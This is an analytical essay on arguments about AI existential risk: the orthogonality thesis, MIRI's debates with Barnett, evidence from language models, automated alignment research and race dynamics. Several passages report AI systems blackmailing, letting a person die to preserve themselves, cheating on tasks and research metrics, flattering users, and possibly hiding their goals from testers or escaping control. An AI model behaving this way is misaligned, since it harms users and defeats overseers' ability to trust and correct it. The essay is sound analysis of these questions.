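Some critics think the real ambiguity is in the word "can" in the orthogonality thesis. Taken literally, the thesis is a claim about what is possible. But people sometimes use it as if it meant that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so that a superintelligence's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals and is almost certain to be bad for us. Critics call this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which the speaker advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The name of the thesis may encourage the stronger reading, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

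We can infer little about risk from the modest claim. A car can go off almost any bridge, but knowing that isn't enough to judge how dangerous it is to drive across one.

Müller and Cannon's question about reflection is also more persuasive if it concerns likelihood. An AI that can think about its goals might usually improve them, even if some AIs never would. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's related suggestion that learning about the world and learning moral values may depend on each other. If so, capable systems might become moral by default, although the orthogonality thesis would still be true. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning does not give a system moral goals. He adds that developers can already train AI systems to pursue almost any score, however pointless, but leaves open whether this would hold for a superintelligence, with its much wider abilities.

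Häggström, following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. Between these extremes, there might be several resting places, some good for people and some bad, and developers would then need to start the AI near a good one.

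Pessimists reply that other premises show harm is likely. They argue that many different goals would lead an AI to seek power (instrumental convergence), and that alignment is so difficult that developers will probably fail to give an AI the goal they intend. Dung reasons this way and concludes that the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely and harmless goals are very hard to instil, but calls both assumptions strong. An optimist who thinks alignment is easy can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis without becoming any more worried.

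### Why the charge rarely refutes a view

To refute an argument by showing that it equivocates, a critic has to establish that no single meaning of the word makes all the premises true, while a defender only has to find one that does. The critic succeeds easily in the feather example because "light" has two well-known meanings and neither makes all the premises true. "Intelligence" is vague enough for a defender to specify a new meaning. But the argument then depends on whether the premises are true in that sense, so the defender has to say more clearly what they are claiming.

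Müller's restatement of the argument on the forum is an example of this. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect. The conclusion follows from these premises, but Müller now doubts the second, because an AI able to escape control might also be able to reflect on its goals. The dispute is then about how capable machines would behave, and people can look for evidence about that.

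Häggström and most of the forum readers denied that the result follows. The reader who thought only that AI *could* escape control said they did not hold the first premise as stated, and those who relied on the difficulty of alignment added a premise to argue that escape was likely. Müller and Cannon had never claimed that AI poses no existential risk, and wrote that they "could well be wrong somewhere". Müller conceded points about how to state the argument, but nobody in these exchanges is on record as changing their view of the risk.

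## Do pessimists treat the evidence from language models consistently?

When Müller and Cannon asked whether a capable AI would keep a bad goal, they and their critics had to rely mostly on thought experiments. Now that millions of people use language models, both pessimists and optimists cite how the models behave. Some critics say pessimists read this evidence unfairly.

The researcher Matthew Barnett has made two versions of this complaint. In 2023 he argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do something that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once thought would be hard, and that this should have made them more hopeful. In 2025 he and his two co-authors argued that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away models' good behaviour while citing their bad behaviour as proof.

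### The wish and the burning building

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote a story about a wish-granting machine to illustrate that any short description of what you want leaves out most of what you care about. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The machine hurls her out. If you also wish for her to be alive, she might survive with terrible burns.

Soares made a similar point in a 2017 talk, using the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

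Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it gives sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Many people concluded that MIRI had been wrong. MIRI usually answered that it had never doubted that AI would understand people, only that AI would care about what they want. Barnett thought this answer was incomplete.

### Three claims about human values

The dispute is easier to follow with three claims kept apart:

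1. AI will not understand human values.
2. People cannot write human values down in a form that a computer can use.
3. AI will not care about human values, even if it understands them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never believed the first claim and had always expected trouble getting an AI to care. His argument was about writing values down, which MIRI sometimes called value identification or value specification. A solution to that problem would be a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns how good the outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could judge it.

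An AI that understands human values does not automatically provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as good as an average person's. Developers could therefore soon use a model like it to judge outcomes while they train another AI. Barnett concluded that if MIRI had considered obtaining such a function a hard and important part of alignment, it should now think alignment is somewhat easier than it had thought. He did not say that alignment was easy, and he left open whether an AI would care about the function's judgments.

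The argument takes one premise from MIRI, about what its researchers used to believe. Most of the replies disputed that premise.

### What each side quoted

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He wrote that MIRI had always been talking about an AI's preferences, which are different from its predictions. The story about the wish was meant to show how much detail those preferences would need. On this view, an AI's ability to predict people well does not solve the problem of giving it the right preferences, just as smoother ball bearings do not make a perpetual motion machine possible.

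Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. His evidence for the claim he did make included a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited an entry that he believed Yudkowsky had written for Arbital, a reference website about alignment. The entry described a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and said that having one "probably solves the whole problem". According to the entry, no proposal for getting such a function had yet survived criticism.

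Rob Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years, went through the quotations one by one. The abstract of the 2016 paper warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Bensinger read the line about extracting preferences as a reference to finding the part of an AI that represents what people want and connecting it to the AI's own goals. He also pointed to a fable from a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, which Barnett had cited. In it, an AI built to produce smiles asks its programmers in good English whether it may inject people with heroin. When they forbid this, it understands them well enough to work out what else they would object to, and it hides its plans.

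Bensinger said that the broom does not misunderstand the word "fill". The example shows how hard it is to define even a small task so that an AI pursuing it as hard as possible does no serious damage. He conceded that the example had caused confusion and that MIRI's phrase "value specification" was vague. MIRI had reluctantly chosen the phrase in 2014 for what he called a "smallish but nontrivial part" of the alignment problem.

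These quotations show that MIRI distinguished understanding from caring long before GPT-4, so people who accuse it of predicting stupid superintelligences are wrong. But the quotations don't refute Barnett, who later cited another Arbital passage saying that building a nice AI is hard partly because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". MIRI's researchers seem to have considered specifying values a real difficulty. It is much less clear that they considered it a large part of the problem, and the smaller the part, the less GPT-4 should have raised their hopes.

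### Is asking a model better than asking a person?

When Barnett restated his claim in the comments, Bensinger thanked him and said he now saw how it differed from the claim about understanding. He still did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function important. An AI could already find out what people value by asking a person, so he wanted to know what problem Barnett would solve by having it ask another AI. Someone else in the thread compared this to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good.

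One practical difference is that a model can judge millions of outcomes during training. It may also have enough knowledge to follow plans that a stranger on the telephone could not. This would make training cheaper and more thorough, but it wouldn't show that the trained AI had learned to care about good outcomes rather than high scores.

Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2024. Any function has to exist physically somewhere, and he gave the example of a person pressing a button to approve what the AI does. An AI whose goal is to get the button pressed might drug the person or take over the button. Barnett thought supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and simpler AI tools could help them. By this point they were disagreeing about future AI systems, so neither could settle the dispute by quoting an old essay.

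Whether the complexity of human values matters depends on how much control developers have over an AI's goals. Suppose specifying a goal takes *N* yes-or-no choices, and training makes those choices at random. The chance of getting the intended goal is then 1 in 2^*N*, or about one in a million for 20 choices. Someone who thinks developers have no control should therefore expect failure even if human values are quite simple, and can fairly say that GPT-4 changes little. But that person should not cite the complexity of values as an important reason for pessimism. If developers have only enough control to instil a simple goal, not a complicated one, a short instruction such as "do what this function rates highly" might make a real difference.

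John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tried to restate MIRI's view, imagined a computer that makes predictions by simulating the universe from its basic physics. It could predict every answer people give about morality, yet nothing inside it would correspond to human values, so there would be nothing to connect to its goals. In principle, then, a system can answer moral questions well without representing human values internally. Language models probably work differently, since they learn from human writing and may well pick up human concepts from it. One commenter thought this made it much easier to direct an AI towards human values than MIRI had once assumed.

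MIRI's defenders also disagreed with each other. One thought that GPT-4 had pretty good moral judgement but that a superintelligence would need far better. Bensinger denied that this was the main issue. He would be satisfied with an AI that helped people build the technology to copy human brains into computers and then switched itself off. Such an AI might not need to think about ethics at all. A critic who showed that models will soon match the best moral philosophers would therefore have answered the first defender but not Bensinger.

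### How to settle what someone believed

Barnett's post now opens with a note stressing that he is not claiming MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. He complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him this way and that other readers had upvoted their replies. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his story about the wish, saying people were misrepresenting the story as proof that he had expected AI not to understand human values. Barnett was unsure whether the note was about him, but he explained again that he had never said this.

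Each side was accusing the other of attacking a claim nobody had made, and they were now arguing more about what old essays had meant than about AI.

Dated quotations help, but both sides had plenty, and their meaning can depend on context. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another user's remark that controlling the earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Barnett thought this showed that Yudkowsky expected AI to master language very late, which might explain the stories about literal-minded genies. Other readers replied that the exchange was about how quickly one ability would follow the other. Bensinger added that misjudging when AI will learn English is different from thinking that learning English is a large part of alignment.

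A post can also change after it is published. A reader who had at first misread Barnett pointed to a paragraph that made his distinction clear. Barnett admitted he had added it after the first replies, but said the original version made the same point elsewhere. Anyone who quotes an online essay in such a dispute should say which version they are quoting.

Memory is not much more reliable. Yudkowsky wrote that if someone had asked MIRI years ago whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting human writing, MIRI would have said yes. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. One reader argued that people who have just read the old essays know what is in them better than an author who remembers writing them over a decade ago. The author still knows the intended meaning better than readers do. A critic can avoid some of this problem by claiming only that a text gives readers a certain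 impression.

The most useful step was to restate Barnett's argument and ask him whether the restatement was right. One commenter summarized his view as saying that an AI's concept of value is now available for people to use, rather than just hidden inside the AI. Barnett called this reasonably accurate. Soares guessed that Barnett thought the Soares of 2016 would have been surprised that an AI could say what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett said this was close, but that GPT-4 could handle much subtler questions. Agreeing on a summary before arguing might have saved them a great deal of time.

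Barnett and Soares could also have made predictions. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, and asked Soares to name a moral task that people could do but models still couldn't by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what a superintelligence should do. He did not expect the next generation of models, trained this way, to come up with the indirect proposals that alignment researchers have since made, such as having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, though he thought this tested the relevant ability only loosely. The result would still have been evidence about AI rather than about MIRI's past views, and Barnett himself wrote that what MIRI argues now matters far more than what it argued ten years ago.

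### Friendly chatbots and alien drives

Barnett's later critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), relies less on old beliefs. It replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate human jobs and would suffer if governments banned superintelligence research, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. The essay opens by acknowledging that critics think the company's work will destroy the world. This conflict of interest doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are inconsistent.

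The essay quotes two passages from Yudkowsky and Soares. In one, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that companies trained the models until they said friendly things, so what the models say is very little evidence of what is going on inside. They also argue that many goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character, and that most of these goals would be disastrous if a powerful AI pursued them.

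The other passage lists six cases of bad behaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to let a person die to save themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
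- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts, and unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy. Together, the two passages suggest a double standard.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that some, such as Hitler, do much worse. They think the cases of AI behaving this way fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that such cases are rare, and that people use AI every day in situations its training never covered but hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Similarly, a colleague's home-made cookies could be poisoned, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without a specific reason.

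The example of a colleague's cookies is a good answer to anyone who thinks hidden malice is likely just because it is possible. But we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about people, very few of whom poison anyone, and whether AI deserves the same trust is in dispute. A salesperson's smile is a closer comparison for AI, because the salesperson's employer pays for it. The smile is some evidence that the salesperson likes you, but much weaker evidence than a stranger's smile would be.

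Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having children and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues find the comparison weak because evolution can only alter genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a model. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will probably grow up to agree. A forum reader objected that fine adjustments don't help if many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, because the adjustments can't select between those goals.

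### Do today's models tell us about superintelligence?

Yudkowsky and Soares's other reason for discounting good behaviour is that today's AI is weak. They write that engineers must solve alignment before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that the solution then has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp break. They expect AIs to spend some time in a position like Microsoft's, too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but unable to take over the world. Developers could observe and fix problems during that period, as they have done from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

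One reader answered that working with weak systems mainly shows developers how often they make mistakes, since models still misbehave in unexpected ways at this easier stage. Another defender of the book, a forum user called S.K., replied that no current model could survive without people, so even a model that wanted to be rid of us has nothing to gain by attacking. S.K. also disputes that the bad behaviour is human, pointing out that GPT-4o developed an obsession with spirals and got users to post about them. Grok played Hitler after being instructed not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, and S.K. argues that hardly any ordinary person would respond to that instruction in the same way. If AIs do turn out to have human drives, S.K. is still not reassured, because people ran Nazi Germany.

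The essay also contains a small internal critique based on Yudkowsky and Soares's support for making people more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the two would accept superintelligent humans, they should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that enhanced people would keep most human instincts, and that no single enhanced person could replace humanity, because that person would need to cooperate with others. The instincts are a relevant difference only if AIs lack something like them, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

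On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent might be just as dangerous, given that people have selfish preferences too. Another complained that the essay dismisses arguments for not being empirical, although good arguments about the future can be purely logical. That is a fair point, but Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, and anyone who does so has to follow the rules for using it.

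### How much should good behaviour count?

One of those rules shows when unequal treatment of good and bad behaviour is reasonable. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model has dangerous goals, and let *E* be the observation that it behaves badly in a test. Then

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*).

In this equation, *P*(*H*) is your credence in danger before the test, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is what it should become if the model behaves badly. Your present credence is a weighted average of the two credences you might have afterwards. If bad behaviour would raise it, good behaviour must lower it, since two numbers can't both be above their average. Yudkowsky explained this rule in 2007 under the name *conservation of expected evidence*, so critics who apply it to him are arguing from a premise he accepts.

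Suppose you give *H* a credence of 0.5, and you think a dangerous model has a 0.3 chance of behaving badly in the test and a safe one has a 0.05 chance. The overall chance of bad behaviour is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. If the model behaves badly, your credence in *H* should rise to 0.15 / 0.175, or about 0.86. If it behaves well, your credence should fall to 0.35 / 0.825, or about 0.42.

Bad behaviour therefore raises your credence by 36 points, while good behaviour lowers it by only 8. This is reasonable, because good behaviour was likely either way and so is weaker evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently give much more weight to blackmail than to politeness, but they can't give politeness no weight. Politeness would have no weight only if dangerous and safe models were equally likely to behave well in the test. They would then also be equally likely to behave badly, so the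 blackmail would not be evidence of danger either.

Small effects also add up. With the same numbers and ten independent tests, your credence in danger should depend on how many tests go badly:

| Bad results in ten tests | Credence in danger afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

A single bad result would be alarming by itself, but one bad result and nine good ones together make danger less likely than before. A list of six bad cases therefore means little until we know how often models had the chance to behave badly and did not. This supports the essay's point that the cases are rare. But polite conversations are not independent tests. If a company has trained a model to be polite, the millionth polite answer adds almost nothing to the first thousand. Good behaviour in a new kind of situation adds more.

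### When good behaviour might be a disguise

Pessimists often add that a dangerous AI might notice that people are testing it and behave well on purpose. That would make good behaviour weaker evidence of safety, but it would also make bad behaviour weaker evidence of danger. For example, an AI able to hide its goals would be unlikely to call itself MechaHitler, as Grok did in 2025. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 that a model is dangerous, and a safe model has a 0.05 chance of behaving badly in a test. If a dangerous model's chance is 0.3, a bad result raises your credence to 0.86 and a good one lowers it to 0.42. If disguise reduces that chance to 0.1, a bad result raises your credence only to 0.67 and a good one lowers it only to 0.49.

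A pessimist could consistently say that today's models are too weak to hide their goals but that later ones will be able to. On this view, good behaviour should count as evidence of good goals now, but as weaker evidence later. Pessimists who believe this should say in advance which abilities would make good behaviour untrustworthy. Otherwise, they could call each new model too clever to trust as soon as it behaved well.

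Another of Yudkowsky's defences is that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. You can predict that a cup of coffee will cool to room temperature without predicting how the steam will curl. Perhaps the theory of AI catastrophe also predicts only an endpoint and implies nothing about chatbots. But the six cases involve chatbots too, so if the theory implies nothing about chatbots, these cases cannot support it. One reader who agreed with much of the essay suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares would be just as worried if none of the cases had happened. If so, they could drop the list without weakening their argument, and the charge of a double standard would no longer apply.

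Another forum writer pointed out that if two theories predict the same observations, those observations can't show which is right. Pessimists have made plenty of predictions that could have failed, for example when they disagreed with people who thought general-purpose AI was impossible in our lifetimes. But an optimist who also expects AI to keep getting more capable, and thinks it will turn out well, may predict the same things as a pessimist until very late, in which case the optimist's view is just as hard to refute.

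### The same test for optimists

The rule applies equally to optimists who explain away bad behaviour. Barnett and colleagues argue that people hardly ever catch AIs plotting, and treat this as direct evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. By the rule, catching AIs plotting more often would have to count in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares. An optimist who dismisses a blackmail experiment because its scenario was artificial should also give little weight to good behaviour in artificial scenarios.

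The theory of human drives may also be hard to test. Human behaviour ranges from kindness to treachery and genocide, so if any behaviour with a human precedent supports the theory, almost nothing an AI does could count against it. The essay criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for the same fault. To make the theory testable, its defenders would need to say how often they expect each kind of behaviour. For example, they might predict that models will blackmail people no more often than office workers would in the same position.

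The same goes for the claim that developers can fix problems as they arise. Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence for it, so they should become less confident if a known problem survives several rounds of fixes or comes back in a form that is harder to detect. They do give bad behaviour some weight, since they call flattery and cheating on tasks plausible future risks. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares infer near-certain extinction from these cases. The rule gives some support to that objection, because raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.99 would take much stronger evidence than one bad test.

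In reply to Barnett's 2023 argument, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger mostly denied that they had ever held the premise he attributed to them. They also denied that his conclusion follows, since a model that judges outcomes well might still not care about them. In a passage about noisy evidence, written before the Mechanize essay, Yudkowsky and Soares denied that friendly behaviour counts for much as evidence. S.K. added the premise that current AIs are too weak to gain anything by rebelling. The commenter who called alien preferences a red herring was willing to give up that premise and was still worried.

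Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and that this had changed some of their views. Another reply to Barnett described language models as a small reason for hope, because AIs might come to think in sentences that people can read, but described the opacity of modern AI as a much larger reason for pessimism. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but stood by the argument. None of the three MIRI researchers said in these exchanges that GPT-4 had made them less worried.

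## Do the optimists' arguments undercut their own conclusions?

Optimists also hold views that critics try to use against them. Some expect AI to solve alignment for us, some want their own side to win a race to superintelligence, and some think AI is easy to control. Few people hold all three views, so a critique of one may not apply to most optimists.

### Is an AI that can solve alignment already dangerous?

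Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, writes "I am not a doomer" in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He says that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI, but he grants that current alignment methods won't work on superhuman systems. Like his old team, he hopes AI will do much of the missing research.

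Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a page on their book's website. They say that people who work directly on alignment usually end up trying to understand intelligence far better, and that scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. An AI that could succeed at it would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". So the plan relies on an unaligned AI that could already deceive the people using it.

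The plan requires AI to become able to help greatly with alignment before it becomes able to do catastrophic harm if its goals are wrong, with enough time in between to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that could help that much would already be capable of such harm. They reason the same way about a proposal to trick an AI with alien goals into rewriting itself as a good one. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that an AI able to do this rewriting reliably could probably tell that someone was fooling it.

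Aschenbrenner accepts that the AI will be very capable and that nobody can yet align a superhuman one. But he does not have to accept the critics' own premise that an AI good at research must also be good at deceiving people and taking power.

### How wide is the window?

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls the range between the two thresholds a "sweet spot" and says it isn't clear that one exists. But he points out that *D* depends on the world as well as on the AI. An AI that could break out of a badly secured data centre might not be able to escape a well-secured one. Better computer security, monitoring for rogue AIs and faster vaccine development would all raise *D*, and AI could help with each of them.

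A rough calculation shows how much this might be worth. If ability doubles every *t* months, AI takes

*t* × log₂(*D*/*H*)

months to get from one threshold to the other. Suppose we measure ability by the length of task that an AI can reliably complete, and that this length doubles every four months. Suppose also that danger begins at tasks eight times as long as those at which AI becomes useful for alignment. Eight is three doublings, so the window lasts a year. Security good enough to double *D* would add four months, and halving the speed of progress would add a year. Nobody knows the real ratio, and task length is a crude measure of either threshold.

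There is some reason to expect *H* to come no later than *D*. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. He adds that a rogue AI would probably have to solve alignment for itself eventually, which is the problem Salib thinks would hold AIs back. This suggests developers will have an AI capable enough to do alignment research before they lose control, but they may not have it for long or be able to get honest work out of it.

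In the *Can we safely automate alignment research* thread on LessWrong, one reader doubted even that *H* would come before *D*. The reader wrote that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at taking control than at alignment research. Carlsmith conceded that AIs may pass through such a range of ability, though it isn't the case that concerns him most. The example also shows a problem with measuring AI on a single scale, since *H* and *D* may require different talents. Developers who trained AIs to be good scientists but poor politicians would have a wider window than those who trained both skills at once.

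*H* may also be lower than Yudkowsky and Soares think. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a forum post that quotes their remark about seventy years, argues that they still think within their own institute's paradigm when trying to address mainstream AI researchers. *H* is high if alignment needs a new theory of intelligence, but it could be quite low if alignment mostly needs a great deal of ordinary engineering. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky thought it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AIs would be easy or even trivial, but also that it would be "fiendishly hard".

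In a later essay replying to their book, Carlsmith questions how well aligned the AI has to be. He accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be nearly worthless to us. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to take power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would make, but many are reliable enough to use. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the good behaviour of AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives. Carlsmith mentions that he is about to join Anthropic, whose safety plans depend partly on automated research.

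Even using the window well might not be enough. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical company that aligns an AI not quite powerful enough to kill everyone. Its next AI is powerful enough, and the company still has to align that one on the first try. The usual answer is to take small steps, so that each AI helps to align a successor only slightly more capable.

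### What automated researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a test in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people trying to supervise an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

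Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47), but it produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some of the Claudes cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore the teacher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven problems the humans tried. The comparison favoured the AI, since each person had at most eight hours and no chance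 to revise, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts.

In the part of the study closest to the optimists' plan, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap on a safety test, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus after Anthropic's full alignment training. So an AI that nobody thinks could take over the world can already help align a more capable one. This is evidence against the view that AI will be no help with alignment until it is too dangerous to use, at least for problems where progress can be scored.

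It is harder to say whether it can do the rest. Chen and colleagues studied only failures that existing tests can measure, and they did not check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no existing test can measure the hard part of alignment.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that an automated alignment programme could fail even if the AI had no wish to deceive anyone and no chance of taking over. Developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about real danger. People may be systematically bad at that judgement, and an AI that learns from their approval will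 tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is about one in 3,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all five share a false assumption that would make them miss the danger, its chance of passing them all rises to about one in 20. Bowkis and colleagues worry that research by copies of one AI will share more of these hidden assumptions than research by different people.

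The plan therefore requires people to be able to check the work, as well as *H* to be below *D*. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people can't check it. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments expose mistakes. He proposes to automate that part first and use the results to develop better ways to check the rest. A LessWrong reader objected that people can investigate an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but can't verify its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that AI companies will meet the same difficulty in other sciences and have commercial reasons to solve it. But he agreed with another reader that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than research on making it safe.

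### If AI is worth racing for, is it safe to win?

Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that the United States must not let China get there first. Similar reasoning is common among companies, including some whose leaders warn of the danger and build anyway. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Whoever first has superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else.
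2. A rival will soon have it unless we get there before them.

The conclusion is that we should hurry. A critic can accept both premises and point out that an AI able to defeat a great power on its owner's behalf could also defeat its owner. Losing control of such an AI would be a catastrophe, and hurrying makes losing control more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the extreme version of this objection, since "anyone" includes the side you support.

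The supporter of the race can reply that an AI can be powerful without being disobedient. Nuclear weapons were decisive in 1945 without having any goals. An AI that plans campaigns and runs its own research is more like a general than a bomb, but a general can be both formidable and loyal. Carlsmith describes an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and such an AI would be decisive in this way. The first premise therefore establishes how bad a loss of control would be, but not how likely it is.

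Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still consistently want to hurry. Suppose that superintelligence under your own control is worth 1 and that losing control of it is worth 0. If you hurry, you get there first but have a chance *f* of losing control. If you are careful, that chance is only 10 percent, but half the time a hurrying rival gets there before you, with the same chance *f* of losing control. Hurrying is then better if *f* is below a limit that depends on how you value a superintelligence under the rival's control.

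| Value of the rival's controlled superintelligence | Hurry if *f* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 25% |

Someone who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as losing control can favour hurrying even at a risk of one in two, but someone who would find that victory tolerable should stop at a much lower risk. The calculation leaves out the possibility that both sides agree to slow down, and it assumes that the rival won't speed up in response. Critics of the race usually dispute those two points, and neither can be settled from premises that they share with its supporters.

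The race argument undermines the plan for automated alignment more seriously. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a forum post, considers a company that has just built the first human-level AI and whose nearest rival is at most a few months behind. If competition is a good reason to press ahead today, it will be a good reason then. So although there may be a period when human-level AI could do alignment work, the company will instead use its AI to build more capable ones, and will continue until the AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

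The post considers the reply that today's AI is far from dangerous, but human-level AI would be close enough to danger that companies would have to slow down. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Either answer would remove the conflict. But a three-month lead allows only three months of careful work, and companies would have to slow down just when their AI had become most valuable to them. Carlsmith, who wants to save some of the available restraint for that moment, admits that people who race to the brink and promise to brake at the last second "justifiably invite skepticism". I expect this to be the hardest of the critiques of optimists to answer for anyone who holds both views.

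### If AI is easy to control, who controls it?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published "AI is easy to control" in late 2023. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who disagrees with them, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Part of their case is that AIs are "white boxes". Employers and governments can influence people only from outside, with pay, threats and arguments, whereas training adjusts an AI's internal connections directly.

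If the optimists are right that a very capable AI can be made to obey reliably, it will obey whoever runs it, including a dictator or a terrorist. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue AI. He thinks many people find rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

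One critic, commenting on *Loss of alignment is not the high order bit for AI risk*, also expects AI to be able to do serious harm through misuse well before it could do so through misalignment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that misalignment scenarios usually involve AI at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, while misuse may require much less capable AI. In one case they cite, researchers easily got a drug-discovery AI to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons.

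"Control" can also mean control by the developer or by the user. When a user persuades a model to break its rules, control passes from the developer to the user. Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models isn't practical. A company could keep its best model to itself, which would reduce misuse by outsiders but concentrate power in the company.

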